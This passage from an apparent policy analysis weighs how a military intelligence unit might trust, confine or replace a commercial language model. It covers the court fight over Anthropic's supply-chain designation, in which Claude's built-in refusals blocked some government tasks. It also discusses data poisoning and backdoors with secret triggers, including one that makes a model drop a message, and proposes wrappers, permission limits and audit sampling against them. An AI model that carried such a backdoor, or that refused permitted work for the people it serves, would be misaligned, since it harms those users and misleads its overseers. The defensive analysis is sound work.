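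The Pentagon also has a principle that its AI should be "traceable", one of five ethical principles it adopted in February 2020. Under this principle, relevant staff should have an appropriate understanding of the technology, with "transparent and auditable methodologies, data sources, and design procedure and documentation". This covers data sources but requires much less than Khlaaf and colleagues ask for, since a person can understand a system reasonably well without tracing every part of it. The principle probably has less practical effect now. In January 2026 Hegseth issued an AI strategy with a subsection headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". In that subsection, according to the federal court for the Northern District of California, he ordered officials to put permission for "any lawful use" into every AI contract. A reviewer who wants auditable data sources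 should therefore make them a contract requirement rather than rely on the principle.

Britain's Ministry of Defence issued its own directive, JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, in November 2024. It covers AI from planning and development to use, and makes named senior officers responsible for ensuring that their organisations follow it. It binds the ministry's staff directly, but suppliers only through their contracts. If a commercial developer refuses to open its records, a British officer is in much the same position as the American reviewer, though it is clear who has to answer for accepting the gap.

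| Rule or guidance | Does it reach pretraining data? | Is it binding on a model supplier? |
|---|---|---|
| Facility clearance and cloud authorisation | No | Yes, for the work they cover |
| Section 1512 | Not by name | Only through the Pentagon's policy and contracts |
| Section 1513 | Yes | Once it is in procurement rules or contracts |
| *Deploying AI Systems Securely* | Hardly | No |
| *AI Data Security* | Yes | No |
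| US "traceable" principle | Yes, in general terms | Only if a contract says so |
| JSP 936 | Yes, as part of development | Only through contracts |

### Why the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk

The best-known official decision about an AI supply chain arose from a dispute over permitted uses and had little to do with any of these rules. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept all lawful uses of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave the company three days to drop those too, and it refused. On 3 March he formally designated it a supply-chain risk.

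He used two statutes, and the differences between them later mattered. The older one, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. The other, a 2018 procurement law, concerns the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, extract data from it or "otherwise manipulate" it to deny or disrupt its use.

The Pentagon's reasons came mostly from a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael. In one passage he sounded rather like Khlaaf and colleagues, warning that the military would be operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party" that might contain hidden biases or backdoors. By "hostile party" he meant Anthropic. He feared that the company would change or disable Claude during a war, not that outsiders had planted something in its training data.

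The Northern District of California court found almost nothing to support this fear. According to evidence the government did not rebut, Anthropic can't reach, alter or shut down a model once it is on the Pentagon's systems. A delivered model stays the same until someone replaces it with a newly trained one, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each replacement first. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. On 27 August the court set aside the designation under the older statute and held that it was unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism.

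The court noted in its ruling that the government had not explained in the record why tests before deployment would fail to find hidden biases. This remark is too optimistic about testing, because tests would miss a backdoor with a secret trigger if nobody typed the trigger. The Pentagon never made this argument, perhaps because it would have applied equally to the models that replaced Claude.

The federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result under the 2018 law in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), decided two to one on 25 September. The majority pointed out that Anthropic admits to building restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped the model from doing tasks for government users. A dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an operation abroad had also left the Pentagon unsure that the model would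 work when needed.

CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critical analysis from a technology industry association, explains that the decision depended heavily on the meaning of two verbs. The majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to allow it. Neither requires bad intentions, so it was enough that Anthropic trains its model to refuse some tasks. Judge Henderson, dissenting, read the law as aimed at subversive and deceptive acts, and objected that the majority's reading would cover any contractor willing and able to enforce restrictions the Pentagon disliked.

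Anthropic lost its case over the supply label on Claude even though it had no remote switch for the model. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's reply that the Pentagon can't use AI systems "trapped in amber". A hash can show that the supplier has not changed the model since delivery, but the court was concerned with what the supplier might train into the next version, which no check on the current files can reveal.

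The appeals court's reasoning therefore concerns a supplier's influence over its own model. The court did not find that anyone had poisoned Claude's training data, or that untraced web text makes a model unfit for military use. The judges came closest to these questions at the hearing in May. According to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026), Judge Katsas, who later wrote the majority opinion, said that even without a kill switch the Pentagon would worry that the model was unpredictable. Axios noted that opacity is common to AI models, and the government's lawyer suggested that the main issue was trust.

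If the concern had been where the training data came from, replacing Claude with ChatGPT and Grok would have been an odd remedy. According to the 2025 transparency index, which covers older models, Anthropic disclosed more about how it acquired its data than either OpenAI or xAI did. The companies may have told the Pentagon more in private, but neither court's account suggests that the Pentagon compared their records.

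The designation also left a gap in protection against planted behaviour. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* reports that, in the Californian case, the government said the designation under the older statute did not stop a contractor from using Claude to write software for a national security system. A backdoored model used this way could do harm without appearing in the finished product or its list of parts.

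The appeals ruling is still in force but may not be final, because Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, treated the request as undecided on 20 November. Morse thought the full court would probably grant the request, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. The Californian judgment does not lift the exclusion, since it concerns the other statute.

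### Which measure answers which threat

In the table, "catches" means that a properly applied measure would normally expose the attack, and "helps" means that the measure would make an attack harder or an investigation easier.

| Threat | Vetting | Bill of materials | Dataset hashes | Signed model | Attested training | Audit | Contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone swaps the model file in transit | No | No | No | Catches | No | No | No |
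| Someone alters a stored dataset | Helps | No | Catches | No | Helps | Helps | No |
| An adversary poisons a page before the crawler copies it | No | No | Helps | No | No | Helps | Helps |
| A paid worker writes poisoned examples | Helps | Helps | Helps | No | No | Helps | Helps |
| Another AI model passes on hidden behaviour in synthetic data | No | Helps | Helps | No | No | Helps | Helps |
| The developer trains on data it did not declare | Helps | No | No | No | Catches | Helps | Helps |
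| An insider changes the order of the training data | Helps | No | No | No | Catches | No | No |
| The supplier adds restrictions to the next version | No | No | No | No | No | No | Helps |
| The model translates "payment" as "payload" | No | No | No | No | No | No | No |

Nothing in the row for poisoned pages catches the attack, and the measures that help there do so mostly after someone has become suspicious.

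### The finding for the intelligence unit

The reviewer can get the easiest protection immediately, because the organisation that runs the secret network holds the model's files. That organisation should check the developer's signature on delivery and recompute the hash every week to detect any tampering since the developer signed the files.

The reviewer should above all ask the developer for a sealed snapshot of the training data and a contractual right to have it searched. If an adversary's websites are discovered two years from now, the unit will know within days whether its model was trained on them. Next, the reviewer should ask for an independent audit of the examples and scores that paid workers produced on the unit's language and region, along with the names of the firms that employed them. Attested training would be useful, but it isn't realistic to demand it for a commercial model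 of this size.

The reviewer should prefer a developer that agrees to all of this over one that refuses. But the records would not justify removing the planted phrase from the list of risks, because even with a valid signature, a complete bill of materials and an honest auditor, the model could still leave out the one message that mattered. The unit's decision therefore depends on how much damage a missing message or a wrongly proposed name could do before someone noticed.

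## Confining the model or replacing it

If the reviewer can neither trace the training data nor rule out a hidden trigger, the intelligence unit can still confine the model to limit the damage from a corrupted output, or replace it with one whose training data somebody controls. Khlaaf and colleagues suggest assessing replacement and hardly discuss confinement, although engineers have long confined untraceable software in systems that can kill people.

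### Software of unknown history

Safety engineers call such software SOUP, for software of unknown provenance. In IEC 62304, the standard for medical device software, the term covers general-purpose software not developed for the device and older software without adequate development records. A commercial language model fits both descriptions. Electronic Design's *Clear SOUP And COTS Software Can Reliably Serve Safety-Critical Systems* points out that many safety standards assume a system will contain SOUP and explain how to treat it.

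Suppose a company builds an infusion pump around an operating system it has bought. *Extending SOUP to ML Models When Designing Certified Medical Systems* (Stirbu, Granlund and colleagues, 2021) sets out what the standard requires. The company must specify what the operating system has to do, plan how to integrate and test it, and work out how its failure could harm a patient. It must also keep a register of such components, follow the faults their suppliers publish, and reassess the risk after every change. None of these steps requires the company to find out who wrote the operating system.

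This weakens AI Now's fourth premise, that safety-critical systems need traceability. They need it for code the manufacturer writes itself, but the same industry accepts untraceable components if the manufacturer can show that their failures won't hurt anyone.

Stirbu and colleagues argue that a machine-learning model from another company should count as SOUP, and that its developer should document the input data, the algorithm and the intended use of the output. Some of the steps are harder to apply to a language model. A pump maker can specify how quickly an operating system must respond, but the unit can't fully specify what makes a summary good.

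The 2010 edition of IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, is more restrictive in one respect, because it does not recommend AI for correcting faults. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) attributes this to such software reconfiguring itself while running. A delivered language model has fixed weights, so this guidance doesn't settle whether engineers may use one for other purposes.

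In 2001 Britain's workplace safety regulator had the consultancy Adelard study how to use software of uncertain pedigree (SOUP) in compliance with the safety standard IEC 61508. *Justifying the use of software of uncertain pedigree*, by Bishop, Bloomfield and Froome, summarises the defences. Engineers can isolate the component, or put it inside a wrapper, a small program that blocks unneeded features and checks whether results are credible. They can also compare its output with that of a second component built differently, or add a safety device outside the software.

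In a chemical plant, for example, a wrapper might accept only temperature settings between 20 and 80 degrees, while a mechanical valve opens at 90 degrees. The valve doesn't depend on the temperature software, so it protects the plant even if a saboteur wrote that software.

### From trusted factories to tested chips

The Pentagon has already had to choose between trusting a supplier and checking its product when buying microchips. For sensitive custom chips, it has relied on trusted foundries, which are accredited factories that keep classified designs away from people without clearance. The current arrangement dates from 2014, when IBM paid GlobalFoundries $1.5 billion to take over IBM's chip business. *NDAA 2023 Mandated Independent Review of USD (R&E) Microelectronics Quantifiable Assurance Effort* (Coleman, 2023) cites this payment as a sign of how difficult the industry's economics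 are.

According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *The U.S. Defense Department's New Thinking on Microelectronics Security* (2019), the military should instead base its trust in a chip on data, "not perimeters". Modern factories already take detailed measurements at each step of production. Inspectors would search these records for signs of tampering, such as an unexplained delay to one batch.

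The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Department of Defense's Transition From a Trusted Foundry Model* (2022) found that the Pentagon had missed a January 2021 deadline for setting supply-chain standards. The National Security Agency had also declined to help lead the work because it couldn't expand quickly enough.

Coleman, then the Air Force's chief scientist, led a panel of 27 experts who called the choice between trusted foundries and checking production data a "false dichotomy". Trusted foundries rely on cleared staff, and nobody can prove that they haven't tampered with a chip. Checking production data can reveal tampering but doesn't keep a design secret. It also works only if companies share proprietary data, and their reluctance to do so was a major barrier in a trial.

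Current policy allows both. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Assured Access to Trusted Microelectronics* (2025) lets officials use accredited suppliers, evidence about the product, or another approved method based on risk. The trusted factories are also still operating. Defense and Munitions reports that GlobalFoundries won a third consecutive ten-year contract, worth $3 billion.

The panel found that the military had concentrated on the wrong stages of production, and this is its most useful finding for a reviewer of AI models. Design, packaging and testing were among the steps most vulnerable to an adversary, while making the wafers in a modern factory was among the least. Guarding a model's finished weights while ignoring the web text and paid raters used to train it would be a similar mistake.

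The military also sets stricter requirements for chips when the possible damage is greater. NSA's *DoD Microelectronics Guidance* describes three levels of assurance, based on how much the country would be affected if the whole system failed and how critical the chip is to that system. Under a similar scheme for AI, a payroll chatbot would need much less evidence than a model that recommends targets. AI Now's traceability mandate, by contrast, would apply to every military use.

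The analogy with chips is imperfect because inspectors can check a finished chip against its design, but nobody designed a language model's individual weights. Inspection therefore reveals less about a model than about a chip, which makes it more important to limit what the model can do.

### Stopping a harmful command

Confinement would work well against the backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted. The model memorised a command that downloads a script from the attacker's web address and runs it immediately. The attacker could rewrite the script at any time, so one command could serve many purposes. On a network with no route to the internet, the download would fail. The model would still be poisoned, but the attacker would gain nothing from this command.

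Isolation would not stop a command that needs no download, such as one to delete the unit's archive of intercepts. To block such commands, the unit should give the model only the permissions it needs. Suppose the model may only search the archive, save a draft and add a name to a review queue. A wrapper program checks each request against this list and rejects everything else. The deletion fails whether the model learned the command from a poisoned page or made a mistake. If the unit gives the model a general command line instead, as Hu and colleagues did, the wrapper has no short list to enforce.

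Some permitted actions, such as sending a report to another unit, can still do harm. A person should approve these after reading the exact request, since a corrupted model might describe it falsely. An analyst can read five requests a day properly, but will probably start approving them without looking if there are 300. The wrapper that vets requests should be ordinary software rather than a second language model, which might have learned from the same poisoned pages.

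American and allied cybersecurity agencies published advice along these lines on 1 May 2026. CISA (2026) lists privilege escalation, in which a program gains rights it should not have, among the risks of AI agents. TechInformed reports that the advice focuses partly on the defence sector. Autokaam's *Five Eyes Guts Agentic Rollouts, Bleeds the Productivity Pitch* recommends putting "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" ahead of efficiency.

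According to PAI Platform's *Five Eyes Agencies Issue Joint Guidance on Careful Adoption of Agentic AI* (2026), the agencies also recommend using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Read literally, this advice would exclude an agent from the intelligence unit even if its training data were fully traceable, because the intercepts are sensitive.

### Why a slanted summary gets through

None of these barriers stops a misleading summary. If the model leaves out the message containing the heron phrase, it makes no forbidden request and needs no internet connection. It produces the fluent page of English the unit asked for, and the wrapper lets the page through.

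Bishop and colleagues illustrate the problem with DUST-EXPERT, a program that advised factories on handling explosive dusts. Users relied on its advice, so a plausible but wrong recommendation was more dangerous than a Windows crash, which they would notice. The developers therefore had to show that the advice was correct. They wrote a formal specification of the calculations, analysed the code, and ran statistical tests to show that fewer than one consultation in 1,000 would give a dangerous result. This worked because each calculation had a single right answer, which a summary of 4,000 messages does not have. Statistical tests would also miss a secret trigger in the model.

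Human approval only partly helps, because an analyst can reject a name the model proposes but can't approve one it left out. To find the omission, the analyst would have to read the original messages, and the unit bought the model to avoid that work.

The unit can check some of the originals, though. Ordinary software could list every message that the summary doesn't cite, and linguists could read 200 of these at random, which at a minute and a half each would take about five hours. Suppose the model ignored ten important messages among 3,900 uncited ones. The chance of finding at least one of them is about

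1 − (1 − 200/3,900)¹⁰ ≈ 0.41

or 41 per cent. If the model hid only one message, the chance falls to about 5 per cent.

A fixed rule would protect the most important messages better. The unit could choose 50 callers whose messages a linguist always reads in the original. The heron phrase could not hide these messages, because the rule depends only on who is calling. The adversary could avoid the rule by using a new telephone, so the unit would still need the random checks.

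A second model from another company could also summarise the messages. Comparing the two summaries would catch many ordinary errors, since the models would often make different mistakes. But it is weaker protection against poisoning, because both models may have been trained on Common Crawl, or one on the other's output.

The unit also needs a fallback in case an intelligence service warns that someone has poisoned the model. Six linguists, each reading for seven hours a day, could read about 1,680 of the 4,000 messages. The unit should decide in advance which messages they would read, and practise working without the model, because analysts who depend on it for years may lose the skill.

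Independent checks are harder to fit into a fast targeting campaign. The Pentagon gave a rate of about 340 targets a day for the Iran war. Spending an hour checking each one would take about 45 analysts working full shifts. A large military could supply that many, but commanders would have to accept the delay and give the analysts evidence that had not passed through the same model.

### Three kinds of replacement

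A replacement could be a commercial model tuned on military data, a model with a public training corpus, or a military-exclusive model.

| Replacement | Control over training data | Capability | Cost to the state | Main remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial model tuned on military data | Only the data added during tuning | Closest to the best commercial models | Lowest for this level of capability | Poison in the original model, and leaks of the tuning data |
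| Open-data model | The state can inspect the corpus and train again without suspect pages | Lower | Low to adapt, moderate to retrain | Unknown authors, and poison that nobody recognises |
| Military-exclusive model | The state chooses everything, if it can gather enough text | Uncertain, and probably lowest if it uses no web text | Highest | Insiders, enemy deception and ordinary errors |

The Pentagon has started with tuned commercial models. In September 2026, Vincent reported early deployments of "military-tuned" frontier models, the most capable kind. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes a contract record showing that the department wanted "minimal refusal rates".

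The intelligence unit might also have a good reason to want a model that refuses less, since one that refuses to translate a discussion of a killing could leave out the most important message of the day. But tuning a model to refuse less doesn't remove anything an adversary planted earlier, and tuning it on intercepts would make it possible to extract them from the model.

With an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download, the unit could run the scanners that need access to the weights. Such a model is not necessarily much weaker. In Anthropic's test of how well models locate Twitter users, the open-weight Kimi K3 came close to the best closed model, although that is weak evidence of how well it would translate intercepts.

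A company can publish a model's weights without its training data. OLMo 3 comes with both, but it is a year old and its largest version has only 32 billion parameters, so it is almost certainly less capable than the best commercial models.

Open data also doesn't prevent poisoning. Hu and colleagues trained their models on FineWeb, a public corpus, with a process modelled on OLMo 3's, and the backdoor survived. The researchers inserted the poison themselves, so the experiment doesn't show that FineWeb was already compromised. With an open corpus, though, the unit can search the data when a warning arrives and, if it has enough money, retrain the model without the suspect pages.

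### What a military-exclusive model would need

Khlaaf and colleagues don't estimate what a military-exclusive model would cost. A common rule of thumb gives the computation needed for training as

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. For a model with 32 billion parameters and 6 trillion tokens, like the largest OLMo 3, this comes to about 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $2.50 an hour to rent, the final training run would cost about $2 million. A run with a thousand times as much computation would cost about $2 billion.

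Neither figure includes staff, failed experiments, data or secure buildings. The larger one is still less than the value of the ten-year contract for trusted chips, but the state would have to spend it again for every new generation of models. A rich country could probably afford a military-exclusive model.

Finding enough text is harder. If each of the unit's 4,000 daily messages contains 100 tokens, a year of intercepts contains 146 million tokens, and collecting 6 trillion would take about 41,000 years. Souly and colleagues used a rule of 20 tokens per parameter for their models. By that rule, ten years of intercepts would suit a model with 73 million parameters, which is far too small to write reliable summaries.

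A state could train a general-purpose model on text from its many units and large archives, and on licensed books and newspapers, but it would probably still need web text for the model to understand slang, technical terms and current events. It could reserve this model for military use and build it without a commercial one, but the model might still learn from the same harbour page and unknown commenters.

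Military data can also be difficult to use, for example in computer vision (software that recognises objects in images). Pierson, a former director for analysis at the US agency that interprets satellite imagery, reports in *Sensing the Threat* that security classification rules scatter the images across organisations and often keep developers from seeing what they need. For targeting, a label such as "tank" isn't specific enough, because the model may need to distinguish a T-72 from a T-90. It also needs new examples whenever an adversary changes its equipment or camouflage.

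These problems are easier to manage for a narrow task. Project Maven, for example, began in 2017 with software that detected objects in drone video. Khlaaf and colleagues also note that models built for a specific military task can be more effective at it. The unit could train a small model only to recognise ship names in its intercepts, and check its output against a list. It would still use the general model, but for fewer tasks.

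### Why a smaller corpus may be no safer

The small size of a carefully chosen corpus doesn't make it harder to poison than the whole web. Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned documents mattered more than their share of the corpus, at least for simple backdoors. If that holds for more complex behaviour, an attacker needs as many documents for a small corpus as for a large one. A small corpus is easier to poison if attackers instead need a fixed share. At 0.1 per cent and 200 tokens per document, an attacker would need 50 million documents to poison 10 trillion tokens but only 50,000 to poison 10 billion.

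A smaller corpus is easier to inspect. At a minute and a half per message, about 230 people could read ten years of the unit's intercepts in a year of full-time work. But only six analysts know the language, and they would need nearly 40 years. They would also have to recognise deceptive messages that an adversary had written to look ordinary.

Intercepts are unusually exposed to this kind of deception because the adversary writes many of them. In the experiments with web comments, a planted comment had a 0.13 per cent chance of getting into the corpus, whereas a message sent over a line the unit taps is almost certain to enter its archive. Over ten years the archive would grow to 14.6 million messages, and the adversary could add 500,000 of its own, equal to 3.4 per cent of that total, without breaking into anything.

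It would have to know or guess which lines the unit was tapping, and nobody has shown that short messages can plant this kind of behaviour. But the experiment by Hu and colleagues suggests the number of documents would not be the main obstacle.

Insiders are another danger. In the Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025), Major Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer, argues that the United States should covertly poison its adversaries' military models. He considers recruiting an engineer who works on the model the hardest and riskiest method, but also the most likely to succeed. Agents might also get in through a university, a contractor or a data store. The United States could pair corrupted training data with decoys and camouflage, so that the model and the battlefield mislead the enemy in the same way.

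Conti expects adversaries to try similar methods against the United States. A military-exclusive model would be an attractive target, because a small team would control all the data and everyone would know that its users were soldiers and intelligence officers. Security clearances would help, but they can't prove that nobody has tampered with the model, a point Coleman's panel made about chip factories.

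A military-exclusive model would still have one security advantage: an adversary could not test its trigger phrase on a public version of the same model. It might plant 500,000 messages and never find out whether they had worked, which could make the attack less attractive.

### The case for commercial models

Supporters of commercial models first point to the range of tasks they can do. Hickey (2024), in *The GPT Dilemma*, argues that general-purpose models greatly reduce the cost of turning civilian technology to military use. For example, a customer-service model can help analyse intelligence, and one that plans deliveries can help supply an army. Hickey, then at OpenAI, which sells such models, presents this mainly as a danger to international stability, because states will struggle to tell one another's civilian and military uses apart. But the low cost also gives each state a reason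 to adopt the models.

Officials also stress speed. *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (Albon, 2025) reported that in July 2025 the Pentagon chose four commercial developers to help it build AI tools for important national security missions. According to Pierson, the department's January 2026 AI strategy treats speed and operational use as decisive. Even buying a finished product takes time. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reported that ChatGPT went through months of security testing before the department approved it for unclassified work. Building a model from scratch would almost certainly take longer.

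Pierson makes the strongest case that falling behind is dangerous. Sensors produce more images than people can examine, and China's forces could detect troop movements in near-real time while American commanders waited for people to review each picture. Pierson considers the technology mature and sees institutions as the main obstacle now. However, this argument is about detecting objects and changes in images, which developers can test against images people have labelled. It gives weaker support for using a model to summarise conversations or recommend whom to watch.

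Wide use can also make software more reliable, because users find faults and developers fix them. Bishop and colleagues give a lower limit for the mean time to failure after a total usage time t:

MTTF ≥ (e × t) ÷ (N × d)

Here N is the number of faults at release, d is the number of failures each fault causes before someone fixes it, and e is about 2.72. If a program has ten faults and each is fixed after its first failure, six analysts who use it continuously for a year can count on only about 1.6 years between failures. With 100,000 years of combined use, the figure is about 27,000 years.

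If wide use helps expose faults, a commercial model with millions of users appears to have an advantage over a military one with a few thousand. But Bishop and colleagues warn that new functions bring new faults that have had little use to expose them, and AI companies release new models every few months. Developers also can't repair one fault in a model's weights as cleanly as they can correct a line of code. Even heavy public use would not reveal a backdoor if nobody typed its trigger.

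Khlaaf and colleagues respond to the case for adoption by saying that commercial models may create risks "disproportionate to the benefits" of using AI at all. Neither they nor the supporters of adoption measure these risks or benefits. Their argument is more convincing for target recommendations, where an undetected error can kill someone, than for translating messages that nobody would otherwise read.

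The harm from falling behind also depends on the alternative. If the unit gave up language models entirely, more than 2,000 messages a day would go unread. If it used a slightly weaker open-weight model, it could still translate all of them, with somewhat more mistakes. Officials can reasonably reject a military-exclusive model that would be years behind, but a small loss of accuracy is a weak reason to refuse every alternative to a closed commercial model. General benchmarks don't measure how well a model translates the unit's intercepts, so the unit should compare the models on its own archive.

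### The unit's choice

The table shows how each option would affect three of the unit's problems, assuming every model runs on the isolated network with minimum permissions.

| Option | A planted phrase makes the model drop a message | The model issues a harmful command | The model translates "payment" as "payload" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial model as delivered | Possible, and the adversary can test the phrase on the public version | The wrapper blocks it | Possible |
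| Commercial model tuned on intercepts | Possible, through web text or the intercepts | The wrapper blocks it | Perhaps less often |
| OLMo 3 | Possible, but the unit can search the corpus after a warning | The wrapper blocks it | Probably more often |
| Military-exclusive model | Possible, through insiders, intercepts or any web text | The wrapper blocks it | Depends on how much everyday language it has learned |

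Replacing the model changes who might plant the phrase and how easily the unit could investigate, but the unit would still need independent checks. Confinement addresses the harmful command whichever option the unit chooses. The reviewer should therefore approve confinement first, because the unit can set it up within months and would need it for any later model too.

The unit should then compare the commercial model with an open-weight model from a permitted supplier on several thousand old intercepts. If the open-weight model makes only slightly more mistakes, the unit should prefer it, because a government laboratory could scan its weights. If the commercial model is much better, the unit can use it to translate and summarise, as long as linguists read the 50 chosen callers' messages and the daily random sample.

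Bishop and colleagues recommend introducing new SOUP in less critical work before relying on it for anything more dangerous. The unit could start with messages its linguists would otherwise leave unread, where an omission by the model would leave the unit no worse off. It should let the model propose people for surveillance only after that trial, and only if an analyst can confirm each person's identity from evidence the model did not supply.
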